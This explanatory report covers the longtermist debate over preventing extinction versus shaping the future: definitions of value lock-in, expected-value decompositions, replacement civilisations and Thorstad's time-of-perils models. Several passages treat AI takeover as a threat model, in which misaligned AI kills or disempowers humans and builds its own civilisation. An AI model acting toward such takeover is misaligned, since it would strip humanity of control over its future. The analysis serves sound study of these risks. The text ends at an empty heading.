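# Value Lock-In and the Choice Between Preventing Extinction and Shaping the Future

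## Two ways to improve the long-term future

Value lock-in is an event that fixes, for a very long time, the values of whoever has the power to shape civilisation. The idea plays a large part in a debate among longtermists, people who hold that making the very long-term future go well is a key moral priority today. They disagree about whether the next researcher's year or million dollars should go to averting extinction or to shaping the future. Extinction-averting work, such as stopping an engineered pandemic, benefits the long-term future by making civilisation more likely to survive. Future-shaping work improves the future given that civilisation does survive, for example by making it less likely that one dictator writes the rules for everyone who comes later.

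Both kinds of work appeal to people because their effects could last so long. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that Homo sapiens has existed for about 300,000 years and that the Earth will stay habitable for roughly another billion years. An effect that lasted for even a small part of that time could outweigh almost anything that happens this century. Extinction seems the most obvious example, since it is permanent. If a civilisation could settle on bad or mediocre values and never revise them, that loss might last just as long.

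### Extinction, existential catastrophe and trajectory change

Extinction can mean the end of Homo sapiens or the end of all Earth-originating intelligent life, including any AI systems that succeed humans. If AI systems killed every human and carried on alone, only the first kind of extinction would have happened. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that an AI takeover would probably go roughly like this, with the AI then building a growing civilisation of its own. Anyone who objects to a takeover on long-term grounds therefore has to hold that the AI's civilisation would be worse than the human one, which is a judgement about how good the future would be as well as about whether there is one.

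An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used nearly this definition in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), covering outcomes that wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". "Humanity" is used loosely here. In a note reproduced in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, Ord extends the word to include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to.

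*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) points out that the extinction of Homo sapiens is neither necessary nor sufficient for existential catastrophe. A catastrophe could happen without extinction if a global totalitarian regime never fell, or if a misaligned superintelligence created a nearly worthless future while keeping some humans around, much as humans keep giant pandas. Extinction might also not be a catastrophe, if humans gave way to successors who went on to do everything worth doing. Philosophers also disagree about what is lost in a catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves compares definitions based on the value actually lost, a drop in expected value, and a loss of potential.

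The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Trajectory change* describes a trajectory change as a persistent change to total value at every point in the long-term future. By that definition, preventing extinction is itself a very large trajectory change. *Past and future trajectory changes* uses the term more narrowly, for improvements made by means other than preventing existential catastrophe. Because the broad definition covers both of the options this report compares, "trajectory change" refers only to future-shaping from here on.

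### What counts as lock-in

In everyday speech, lock-in is a state that nobody can leave. Some writers use the term similarly. Ord describes key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming "almost impossible to change". *What is lock in* summarises MacAskill's version as one ideology or value system taking control of a region or the whole world and persisting for an extremely long time.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) instead defines lock-in by uncertainty. An important feature of the long-run future, such as who governs or what they value, is locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty before that time about how it would eventually turn out, and much less afterwards because far fewer possibilities still have a non-trivial probability.

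This definition of lock-in uses the uncertainty of a hypothetical, hyper-informed observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours run their course, but who still treats things like the weather and the DNA of future people as chance. Lock-in happens when the spread of that observer's predictions narrows. If the definition used our own uncertainty, lock-in would happen every time somebody learned something.

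Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman apply this idea to values and call the result global value lock-in. Before lock-in, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and anyone powerful is very unlikely to adopt values from outside it. A permanent lock-in lasts until the civilisation ends, but the term also covers lock-ins that end earlier, provided they last at least millions of years and substantially affect how good the future is.

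The everyday and uncertainty definitions differ in the case of an ageless ruler who could change any policy tomorrow but never will. Nothing is impossible to change, so there is no lock-in on the everyday definition. But before the ruler took power, a policy might have been any of dozens, and now an observer would strongly expect one. That is lock-in on the uncertainty definition, which is surely the right answer. Forethought's essay treats such rulers as one of the central scenarios the concept needs to capture. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman raise the further problem that "impossible to change" doesn't specify for whom change must be impossible. If someone builds an AI system to dislike a certain change, it is hard to say whether that change is possible for the system.

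This example depends heavily on the words "never will." If the ruler instead had a 1% chance of a change of heart each century, independent of the centuries before, the chance of at least one change would be about 63% over ten thousand years and practically 100% over a million. A policy that looks immovable to everyone alive can therefore still be likely to change on the timescales that longtermists care about.

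A constitution that permits amendment can lock in a procedure without locking in the policies it produces. For example, it may be almost certain that citizens will set the tax rate by voting a thousand years from now, while the rate itself remains as uncertain as ever. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could plausibly be good to have an institution of this kind, one that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. But if the observer is confident that nobody will ever use the right to amend, the case is the same as that of the ruler.

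These cases differ in correctability, the probability that a civilisation on a bad course will be both able and willing to change it. The ruler is able to change course but unwilling. The uncertainty definition doesn't capture this difference well, as those who proposed it admit. It covers both a group that rashly fixes its first guess about the ideal society and a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains open to doing so. Someone worried about moral mistakes should view the two very differently.

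A society stuck in a cycle of boom and bust is a problem for a different definition, on which a locked-in state is one that persists. Very little persists in this society, because wages, building and hunger are always rising or falling. The observer still can't say whether the year 50,000 will fall in a boom, but can now rule out steady growth and predict the average level of welfare across a full cycle fairly well. If total welfare over the long run is what matters, then that average is the relevant feature, and it is locked in even though the society keeps changing.

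These definitions have no sharp boundaries, since "notable" uncertainty and "much less" are matters of degree. The Forethought essay therefore focuses on persistent path-dependence, meaning an effect that could easily have gone otherwise, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes the expected value of the future. The essay's example is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant world power after superintelligent AI arrives. Which country won could still matter in the very long run, even though the winner's system of government might change dramatically over the following centuries. The opposite of persistence is wash-out, in which an action's effects fade until they make no expected difference to the far future.

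### Putting a value on a future

Nobody knows which future will happen, so comparisons between actions use expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, if there is a 20% chance of a future worth 0 and an 80% chance of one worth 50, in arbitrary units, the expected value is 40.

To say what a whole future is worth, Ord draws a curve. Its height $v(t)$ is the value of humanity at time $t$, and it runs from the present, $t=0$, to the end of humanity's future at $t=\tau$. The total value is the area under the curve, which equals the average height times the duration:

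$$V = \int_0^{\tau} v(t)\,dt = \bar{v}\,\tau$$

In this picture, work to prevent extinction mostly increases $\tau$, and work to shape the future increases $\bar{v}$. This assumes that value is at least roughly quantitative, so that it can be added up, and that each bit of value belongs to a particular time. These assumptions rule out some theories, such as the one that ranks futures by the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live. Ord also gives later value the same weight as earlier value. The framework does not cover parts of morality that are not about value, such as rules that one must never break.

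The curve stops at $\tau$, and by convention the empty future after that has zero value. Extinction is still a loss under this convention, because it removes all the area that would have come later, and the deaths themselves are a loss too. The convention also allows that the universe could still contain something of value after extinction, since other animals might live on. A comment in the discussion of *Existential risk, and an alternative framework* defends the convention on the ground that the curve measures only the value that humanity affects through its choices, and humanity makes no more choices after extinction.

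Zero also marks the point below which a future is worse than no future. Bostrom assumed in 2003 that future lives would be worth living. He called this a weak assumption because any civilisation able to settle other galaxies could probably also provide minimally good conditions. The value of preventing extinction depends heavily on whether he was right.

With these conventions it is possible to split what an action achieves into two parts. The split comes from *Beyond Existential Risk*:

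$$\Delta EV_x = (P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b)$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $x$ is the action under consideration, and $b$ is the baseline, in which one simply wastes the time or money.
- $\Delta EV_x$ is the gain in expected value from doing $x$ instead of $b$.
- $P_x$ is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if one does $x$, and $P_b$ is the same probability under the baseline.
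- $K_x$ is the expected value of the future if one does $x$ and no existential catastrophe happens, and $K_b$ is the same quantity under the baseline.

If a catastrophe is worth zero, the expected value of doing $x$ is $P_xK_x$ and that of the baseline is $P_bK_b$. Subtracting the second from the first, then adding and subtracting $P_xK_b$, gives the formula. The formula's first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from making catastrophe less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better if there is no catastrophe.

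Suppose the baseline chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80% and the future is then worth 50 units, for an expected value of 40. A biosecurity project raises the chance to 81%. Its existential impact is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, and its trajectory impact is zero. A project on constitutional safeguards keeps the chance at 80% but raises the value of the future from 50 to 51. Its trajectory impact is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. At equal cost, the constitutional project is better, but if it added only half a unit, its impact would be 0.4 and the biosecurity project would be better. These numbers are invented, and the real dispute is about which numbers to use.

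The two terms can also have opposite signs. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but would also bring a lasting increase in authoritarian control that makes all later civilisation 5% less valuable. If the future is otherwise worth 100 units, the existential impact is +1 and the trajectory impact is −5, so the world is 4 units worse off. The government would still be the better choice under Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

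The formula separates futures by whether an existential catastrophe occurs, but the zero-value convention is about extinction. An unrecoverable dystopia counts as an existential catastrophe, so the formula gives it a value of zero, although it might be far worse than nothing. If catastrophe instead had some fixed negative value $D$, the first term would become $(P_x - P_b)(K_b - D)$, and preventing catastrophe would be worth more. The other option is to separate futures by whether all Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct. The zero would then fit, and every lasting dystopia would lower $K$. Preventing a permanent tyranny would move from the first term to the second, so the same work would count as shaping the future instead of reducing existential risk.

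### How the debate took shape

Late in the twentieth century, fears of nuclear winter drew the attention of scientists and philosophers to the risk of human extinction. In 2003, Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives, even on a conservative count that includes only biological humans living around other stars. He concluded that safety matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today can hasten or delay progress by years or decades at most. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of at least that long. He therefore called reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four" for a standard utilitarian.

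In 2013 Nick Beckstead accepted the astronomical stakes but pointed out that the argument shows only that humanity's long-term potential matters enormously, and doesn't show that reducing existential risk is the best way to increase that potential. Social norms, political systems and founding documents such as the US Constitution could easily have been different, and some of their effects might also last. Preventing extinction would be better than making the future one-millionth better. But the size of a problem is only weak evidence that it is the better one to work on, because progress on a bigger problem may be much harder, or many more people may already be working on it. Beckstead suggested the broader goal of making the path-dependent aspects of the far future go as well as possible.

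Lock-in then became central to the discussion. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorted existential catastrophes by the kind of world they lock in: one without humans (extinction), one without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or one whose civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form (unrecoverable dystopia). Two years later, MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (quoted in Schliesser's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, 2022) compared history to molten glass, in which society can still take many shapes but may at some point set into a beautiful or deformed one, or shatter first.

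Not everyone accepted that society is still malleable, or that anyone can shape it on purpose. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, found no historical example in the book that convincingly combined significance, persistence and contingency, MacAskill's three measures of long-term effects. Even if the early abolitionists ended slavery 300 years sooner than it would have ended otherwise, Plant observed, 300 years is short compared with a million. This is a fair objection about the historical record, but whether it applies to the future depends on whether new technology can make values last longer than they ever have.

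In March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people looking for the best ways to help others, held a week-long debate on this choice. Users marked how strongly they agreed or disagreed with the statement "On the margin, it is better to work on reducing the chance of our ...". Footnotes defined "on the margin" as where the next undecided funder or talented person would do the most good, and "our" as referring to Earth-originating intelligent life. They also limited "increasing the value of futures" to means other than reducing extinction risk.

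The second footnote caused the most trouble. Under it, AI systems could kill every human being without causing "our extinction", and some participants who saw AI as the main threat said their vote depended on how to count that case. One voter ignored the footnote. Later that year, in *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill instead grouped extinction and permanent disempowerment together as failures to survive, and argued that making surviving futures flourish deserves roughly the same priority as ensuring survival.

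Apart from the wording, there are three substantive questions. The first is whether extinction is the most permanent lock-in or a set of values could last as long. The second is whether bad lock-in could be the greater danger, either because it is more likely or because a future can be worse than an empty one. The third is how the prospect of later correction affects the choice between preventing extinction and shaping the future. If future people would find and fix most of their inherited mistakes, then $K_b$ is already high and the main task is to make sure there are future people. If they can't or won't, later generations will have to live with whatever values were locked in.

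## Is extinction the ultimate lock-in?

The case for putting extinction first rests on three premises: extinction is irreversible, it settles every feature of the future at once, and preventing it has lasting effects, whereas the effects of most other actions probably fade. Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, call the non-existence of humanity a "persistent state par excellence". Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, describes the same intuition, that hardly anything people do today could predictably affect the world trillions of years from now, but that preventing extinction in the next decade seems to be an exception.

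Whether extinction is irreversible depends on what dies out. Homo sapiens will almost certainly not evolve again. But longtermists care about how much value the future holds, and other beings could live valuable lives here after humans are gone. The future would be permanently empty only if all intelligent life in our part of the universe died out and nothing ever replaced it.

How much human extinction locks in depends on whether another civilisation could follow ours. If our region stayed empty for ever, the hyper-informed observer in Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition of lock-in would have nothing left to be uncertain about, since there would be no governments or values there. No other lock-in could be so complete. But if another species might rebuild civilisation, the observer would learn from human extinction only that humans won't be in charge, and would still be very uncertain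 about the values of whoever came next.

### Who might come after humans

MacAskill thinks our region of the universe would probably not stay empty if humans died out. If most other mammals survived, he thinks there is a more than 50% chance that another species would develop higher intelligence and technology and rebuild civilisation. There would be hundreds of millions of years for such a species to evolve before the Earth became uninhabitable. Even if none did, he gives around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle the region.

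If these replacements would be as good as humans, MacAskill says, preventing human extinction is worth perhaps 75% less than it first appears. He doesn't spell out the arithmetic, but it is short. Take both chances to be exactly one half. No new species on Earth fills the gap in 50% of cases, and in half of those no aliens do either, so our region stays empty in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases. In the other 75%, somebody equally good takes over and the long-term loss is zero. (The deaths themselves are a separate loss, which no replacement makes up for.)

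More generally, let $H$ be the value of a human future and $R$ the value of a replacement civilisation's future. Let $p$ be the chance that another species on Earth rebuilds civilisation, and $q$ the chance that aliens arrive if none does. The expected long-term loss from human extinction is then

$$L = H - \left[1-(1-p)(1-q)\right]R$$

With $p = q = 0.5$, the bracket equals 0.75. The loss is then $0.25H$ if the replacements are as good as humans and $0.625H$ if they are half as good. If they were more than a third better than humans, the loss would be negative and human extinction would be a long-run improvement. Anyone who wants to prevent extinction for the sake of the long-term future therefore has to believe both that civilisation is better than nothing and that the replacements wouldn't be much better than us.

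Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that another species would rebuild civilization after human extinction, as he explains in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion held during that year's debate week. Eyes and flight evolved several times independently, so it would not be surprising if they evolved again. Mogensen draws on Russell Powell's book *Contingency and Convergence* to suggest that cumulative technological culture, in which each generation builds on the techniques of the last, is different. If so, a second species like ours is very unlikely to evolve. An engineered pandemic that killed every human but spared most other life might then be the main way for Earth-originating intelligent life to end.

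The evolutionary record is hard to interpret here. Animals have existed for more than half a billion years and only one lineage has built a technological civilisation, which fits Powell's view. But that lineage took over the planet almost as soon as it could, leaving little room for a second, so we wouldn't expect to see two even if the capacity evolves fairly easily. The estimate matters a good deal. If $p$ is 5% instead of 50%, equally good replacements reduce the value of preventing human extinction by about 53% instead of 75%. If the chance of aliens is also only 10%, the reduction is about 15%.

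MacAskill himself cautions that the catastrophes most likely to end intelligent life on Earth would also threaten the planet's long-term habitability. His figure of more than 50% is for a catastrophe that most mammals survive. After a worse one, much more would have to evolve again.

Part of his support for the alien estimate comes from *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). If life has to pass several improbable "hard steps" to reach our level, the chance of success rises steeply with time. On most assumptions, more than 99% of advanced life should then appear later than today, which makes humans look oddly early. Hanson and colleagues explain this by supposing that "loud" civilisations expand across the universe and prevent latecomers from evolving, so advanced life can only appear before they arrive. They estimate that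 loud aliens already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that we could meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. That is a lot to infer from the date of our own arrival, the number of hard steps in Earth's history and a sky without visible aliens. Someone who doesn't find our earliness surprising has little reason to accept this explanation.

Maxime Riché goes further in *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, estimating that other civilisations would take 84% of the resources a spacefaring humanity would have used. But Riché acknowledged in Tremlett's symposium that the result depends on evidential decision theory, under which people should treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will do. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice causes, the claim that others would take most of the resources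 could be quite wrong.

### Whether replacements would be as good

In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Riché starts from the mediocrity principle, the assumption that we are typical until we learn otherwise, and proposes that humanity's civilisation would produce about as much value as other spacefaring civilisations. A commenter on the forum version of Greaves's paper makes a similar guess about a future species on Earth, pointing out that the last mass extinction may have helped mammals, and eventually humans, emerge.

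Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, found this implausible. John argued in Tremlett's symposium that people can steer the human future towards what they judge best but have no control over what aliens do. Riché replied that the hypothesis concerns the expected value of the two civilisations, not control. MacAskill then raised a harder problem. If we could make our future much better or much worse by working together, should we expect a typical alien civilisation to match our future as it stands, the better version or the worse one? Any choice looks arbitrary. MacAskill thinks it makes more sense to ask whether humanity is currently doing better or worse than a civilisation picked at random.

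*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* raises the possibility that animal, alien or AI successors would do worse with space than humans or their descendants. In that case, the prospect of replacement might strengthen the reason to keep humans alive. If $R$ were $-0.5H$, for instance, the loss from human extinction would be $1.375H$, which is more than if the region stayed empty. Assuming equal value seems a reasonable starting point when we know nothing about the replacements, but that assumption deserves little weight.

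Some philosophers would reject the calculation because they don't think one civilisation can make up for the loss of another. *Why prevent human extinction?* (Fanciullo 2024) discusses Johann Frick and Samuel Scheffler, who hold that humanity has value in itself, beyond the welfare of the people in it. Frick compares this value to that of great works of art, which a new painting can't restore once they have burned. On this view, a flourishing species of intelligent raccoons wouldn't restore the value lost with humanity.

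Fanciullo argues against such views with a long series of possible futures. Everyone's life is barely worth living in the first future and barely not worth living in the last, and each step between them changes a single life. If humanity's own value counts for anything, it seems that some future with more bad lives than good ones must be better than extinction, unless that value disappears at some arbitrary point in the series. Fanciullo concludes that only welfare matters here, which would mean that equally happy replacements fully make up for the loss of humanity. Frick's defenders might instead accept the uncomfortable result that a future with more bad lives than good ones can be better than extinction, since the survival of something precious may seem to justify a very slightly negative balance of welfare.

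### AI takeover

If a pandemic wiped out humanity, others could later take our place, but after an AI takeover the AI systems would probably take it themselves by building their own civilisation.

Some humans might also survive an AI takeover. Commenting on Hutchinson's post in 2026, MacAskill put the chance that the human species outlasts the century after a takeover at more than 50%, and perhaps 80% or more. He reasons that our whole present civilisation needs only about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so a few AI systems with a weak motive to keep people alive, such as curiosity or an old promise, would be enough. Hutchinson raises the opposing worry that misaligned AI might have far-reaching goals quite alien to ours and use the atoms in our bodies for something else.

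Whether AI safety work counts as preventing extinction depends on what "extinction" means. During the debate week, MacAskill distinguished four aims: ensuring that Earth-originating intelligent life has a future at all, making it more likely that humans control that future, improving human-controlled futures, and improving AI-controlled futures. Most AI safety work aims to keep humans in control. If "extinction" means the end of all Earth-originating intelligent life, that work counts as shaping the future, even when the danger is that AI kills all humans.

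Reclassifying work to prevent AI takeover doesn't change its value. Suppose a human-controlled future is worth 50 units and an AI-controlled one is worth 10. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point then adds 0.01 × (50 − 10) = 0.4 units of expected value. If the AI-controlled future is worth nothing, the gain is 0.5 units, the same as if takeover ended all intelligent life.

But the classification does mean that one popular argument for preventing extinction can't be used for AI safety. The argument is that we can predict whether there will be a civilisation in the far future but not how good it will be. Forethought's essay raises the question of why someone should feel entitled to a view on whether an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one, but not on whether a future dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China. A natural reply is that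 human futures resemble each other far more than they resemble anything an AI would build. MacAskill answers that human-directed futures probably still differ dramatically in value.

The possibility of replacement can also make AI takeover look worse than other causes of human extinction. MacAskill notes that an AI civilisation would plausibly keep aliens out of our region, and it could presumably also stop another species from rebuilding civilisation on Earth. If the AI created nothing of value, the whole of $H$ would be lost. On MacAskill's figures for equally good replacements, the long-run loss from a pandemic that killed every human would be only $0.25H$. The AI's civilisation would have to be at least 75% as good as ours for takeover to be no worse than the pandemic.

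### How likely is extinction?

Estimates of the risk this century range from well under 1% to about 90%. The lowest comes from Fin Moorhouse, a co-author of MacAskill's, and the highest from Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium on AI development. Both took part in Tremlett's symposium. The philosopher David Thorstad collects some better-known figures in *High risk, low reward*. These people were estimating the probability of different events, which is why their numbers seem to contradict each other.

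| Who | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Moorhouse, 2025 | All Earth-originating intelligent life, including AI, dies out this century | Well under 1% |
| MacAskill, 2025 | That extinction becomes unavoidable this century, even if it happens much later | 1–5% |
| MacAskill, 2026 | An event by 2100 stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars | Under 1% |
| Oxford conference participants, 2008 | Humans die out by 2100 | 19% (median) |
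| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 1 in 6 |
| Colbourn, 2025 | Misaligned superintelligence wipes out the biosphere this century, without a moratorium | About 90% |

Moorhouse counts surviving AI systems as intelligent life, and struggles to imagine an AI catastrophe that destroys the AI too. Ord's one-in-six estimate includes AI takeovers and permanent dystopias, so someone could accept both figures. Colbourn thinks the AI systems probably wouldn't count as life or matter morally, which would make a takeover as bad as total extinction. Tremlett, who ran the debate, hadn't meant a world of unconscious machines to count as survival either, but the official definition referred only to intelligent life.

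Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether the AI systems would be conscious. MacAskill thinks that if AI took over, there is at least an 80% chance that many of them would be. This surprised David Manheim, another participant, since unconscious systems would probably be simpler and more useful to build. Colbourn pointed out that AI shares no biology or evolutionary history with us. Moorhouse replied that octopuses seem conscious, although their last common ancestor with vertebrates was a simple worm. Either consciousness evolved more than once or a very basic nervous system is enough for it, and in both cases it seems to arise fairly easily. The example is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence about computer chips, because octopuses are still animals with neurons.

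Suppose someone accepts Colbourn's 90% chance of takeover and MacAskill's 80% chance that the resulting AI civilisation would contain many conscious beings. The chance that takeover leaves nobody who matters is then 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%. Someone who agrees about consciousness but thinks takeover is only 10% likely gets 2%. Different views about consciousness therefore explain much of the gap between 90% and the low estimates, but people also disagree about whether AI will take over at all.

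Nobody in the symposium derived these numbers from a model. MacAskill introduced his 1–5% with "idk". His later figure of under 1% also depends on the assumption that another technological species would probably evolve after a pandemic, so anyone persuaded by Powell should give a higher estimate. One reader asked whether he had considered mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that existing immune systems might fail to recognise.

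Moorhouse concludes that if total extinction has less than a 1% chance of happening this century, even eliminating the risk would raise the chance of survival by less than one percentage point. MacAskill, by comparison, thinks there is a more than 50% chance that some event by 2100 will meaningfully affect the long-term value of civilisation, though he thinks it less likely that anyone could predict whether the effect would be good or bad.

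### Surviving one century is not permanent

Extinction with no replacement is final, but surviving one catastrophe doesn't rule out a later extinction. If humanity avoids a catastrophe in 2090 and dies out in 2150, preventing the first catastrophe gained sixty years. Hutchinson concedes that a later extinction could cancel out the benefit of preventing an earlier one. Ben Millwood, commenting on the same post, argued that extinction prevention has an enormous long-run effect only if the risk is high now and later becomes permanently very low, because otherwise prevention just delays extinction.

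Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* shows how much this matters with a simple model that builds on work by Ord. Humanity faces the same extinction risk $r$ in every century, each century it survives is worth $v$, and after extinction there is no more value. The chance of surviving the first $i$ centuries is $(1-r)^i$, so the expected value of the world is

$$V[W] = v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

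Now suppose some action $X$ cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$, from $r$ to $(1-f)r$, and leaves the risk in later centuries alone. The chance of surviving this century rises from $1-r$ to $1-(1-f)r$, and nothing else in the sum changes. The new expected value is

$$V[W_X] = \frac{v\left[1-(1-f)r\right]}{r}$$

and the gain from the action is

$$V[X] = \frac{v(1-r+fr)-v(1-r)}{r} = fv$$

The risk $r$ cancels out because it has two opposing effects. The action raises the chance of survival by $fr$, which grows with the risk. But a higher risk also makes later extinction more likely, so the future that the action protects is worth only $v/r$, counting the present century. The product of $fr$ and $v/r$ is $fv$.

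If the risk is 20% per century, the world is worth $4v$, where $v$ is the value of one century, and halving this century's risk raises that to $4.5v$. At 2% per century, the world is worth $49v$, and halving this century's risk also adds $0.5v$. Even eliminating this century's risk adds only $v$, which is a great deal by ordinary standards but not astronomical. Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good than cutting the risk by a trillionth.

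Cutting risk from 20% to 10% is arguably harder than cutting it from 2% to 1%, so one might prefer to compare reductions of equal absolute size. That comparison makes reducing risk even less valuable for anyone who thinks the risk is high. Reducing it by a tenth of a percentage point gains $0.5v$ when the risk is 0.2% but only $0.005v$ when it is 20%.

Reducing risk for longer doesn't help much either. Eliminating all risk for the next $N$ centuries gains $Nv$, and cutting the risk from 20% to 18% in every century forever gains only five-ninths of $v$. The gain would be astronomical only if we reduced risk drastically for an enormous length of time.

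The centuries might also become more valuable as civilisation grows. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, a 10% relative cut in a 20% risk gains $0.5v$ instead of $0.1v$. If it grows with the cube of that number, as it might for a civilisation expanding through space in every direction, the gain is $60.5v$. With exponential growth, the expected value of the world at 20% risk becomes infinite once value grows by 25% a century, or about 0.2% a year. Thorstad considers indefinite exponential growth implausible. At 2.1% growth a year, today's income per person would pass $10^{100}$ dollars within 110 centuries.

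*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a related conclusion about people's incentives. Parents who care about their children can partly or fully hedge against their own deaths, because their descendants will benefit from long-term investments. Nobody can hedge against extinction this way, so a greater risk of extinction makes people more impatient and gives them less reason to invest in preventing it. This may help explain why humanity spends so little on reducing catastrophic risks.

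Constant risk also lowers the value of shaping the future, because any improvement lasts only until extinction, but not by the same amount as it lowers the value of preventing extinction. In Thorstad's model with 20% risk, making every future century 1% better gains 1% of $4v$, or $0.04v$. Cutting this century's risk by 1% of its current level gains $0.01v$. Improving the future therefore gains four times as much, provided that the improvement lasts as long as civilisation, and this ratio grows as the risk falls.

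### The time of perils

Preventing extinction regains its enormous value if the danger is temporary. The time of perils hypothesis, often traced to the astronomer Carl Sagan, holds that humanity has acquired the power to destroy itself before learning to manage that power. On this view, risk will stay high for a while but fall to a very low level if we survive this period.

To put this in Thorstad's model, let the risk be $r$ for $N$ centuries and a much lower $r_l$ from then on. Once humanity is safe, its expected future is worth $V_{\text{SAFE}} = v(1-r_l)/r_l$. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ now gains

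$$V[X] = fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + fr(1-r)^{N-1}V_{\text{SAFE}}$$

The first term can never exceed $v$. The second can be huge, because it contains the value of the whole safe future. It also contains the chance of surviving the remaining $N-1$ dangerous centuries, which shrinks quickly as $N$ grows. For a 10% relative cut in a 20% risk, *High risk, low reward* gives these gains:

| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
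|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

Without any fall in risk, the gain would be $0.1v$. A short dangerous period followed by a very safe future makes the same action up to 1,600 times as valuable, or more if later risk is even lower. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, nearly all the advantage disappears. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% daily chance of dying. It makes sense to spend a lot on surviving if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

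Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser and that this will greatly reduce the risk. Thorstad replies that they say little about how this would happen or why the effect would be so large. For example, greater unity between countries would give governments more reason to prevent global catastrophes. But even if all countries merged into one, the population a government cares about would grow only twentyfold for a country with 5% of the world's people, and about sixfold for India or China. That would help, but Thorstad thinks the hypothesis needs a change orders of magnitude larger.

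Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their resources on safety. In his model, risk can rise for centuries and then fall towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis but notes that consumption drives the risk in the model, whereas the people most worried about extinction mainly fear new technology. Safety research can also create dangers. For instance, technology for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it. The result also assumes that societies allocate their resources optimally, which they hardly do now.

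Space settlement would protect humanity from any disaster confined to one planet. However, Ord puts the risk from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes at only one in ten thousand over the next century, and engineered pathogens and hostile AI could travel between planets. Thorstad allows that the distances between stars might eventually protect a widely scattered civilisation, but he expects this to take many millennia, which is far too long for the time of perils to be short.

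This last estimate may be much too slow if AI greatly accelerates technology. Forethought's essay calculates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to launch small spacecraft at close to light speed towards every star system in the Milky Way and other galaxies. Thorstad also sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. This is a large omission because many people who expect the danger to end soon expect AI to end it.

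Someone can also doubt all of these arguments and still give the time of perils hypothesis a serious chance. Suppose there's a 10% chance that risk falls to 0.01% after two centuries, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% forever. The expected gain from the same 10% cut in risk is about $16v$, nearly all of it from the first possibility. So although Thorstad's result makes the value of preventing extinction depend on the time of perils hypothesis, that value can be high even if we aren't confident that the hypothesis is true.

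Still, whatever made humanity safe would have to keep it safe for thousands of centuries, through every later change of government and technology. Mogensen, who worries that improvements to values and institutions will wash out, accepts that survival becomes highly stable only if some version of the hypothesis is true. Millwood, commenting on Hutchinson's post, noticed that the same mechanism might also preserve ideas and social structures, which may become as hard to eradicate as humanity itself if people spread so widely through space that no single disaster can reach everyone.

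## Could locked-in values last as long as extinction?

Many longtermists put extinction first because they expect the effects of almost everything else to wash out. In Tremlett's symposium, Mogensen worried that efforts to nudge values and institutions towards the best possible outcomes are far more vulnerable to wash-out than survival is, unless some lock-in event occurs. Hutchinson shares the worry, because plenty of people have tried to cause lasting change and completely failed, and the effects of actions often fade within years, let alone millennia.

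### How wash-out discounts the future

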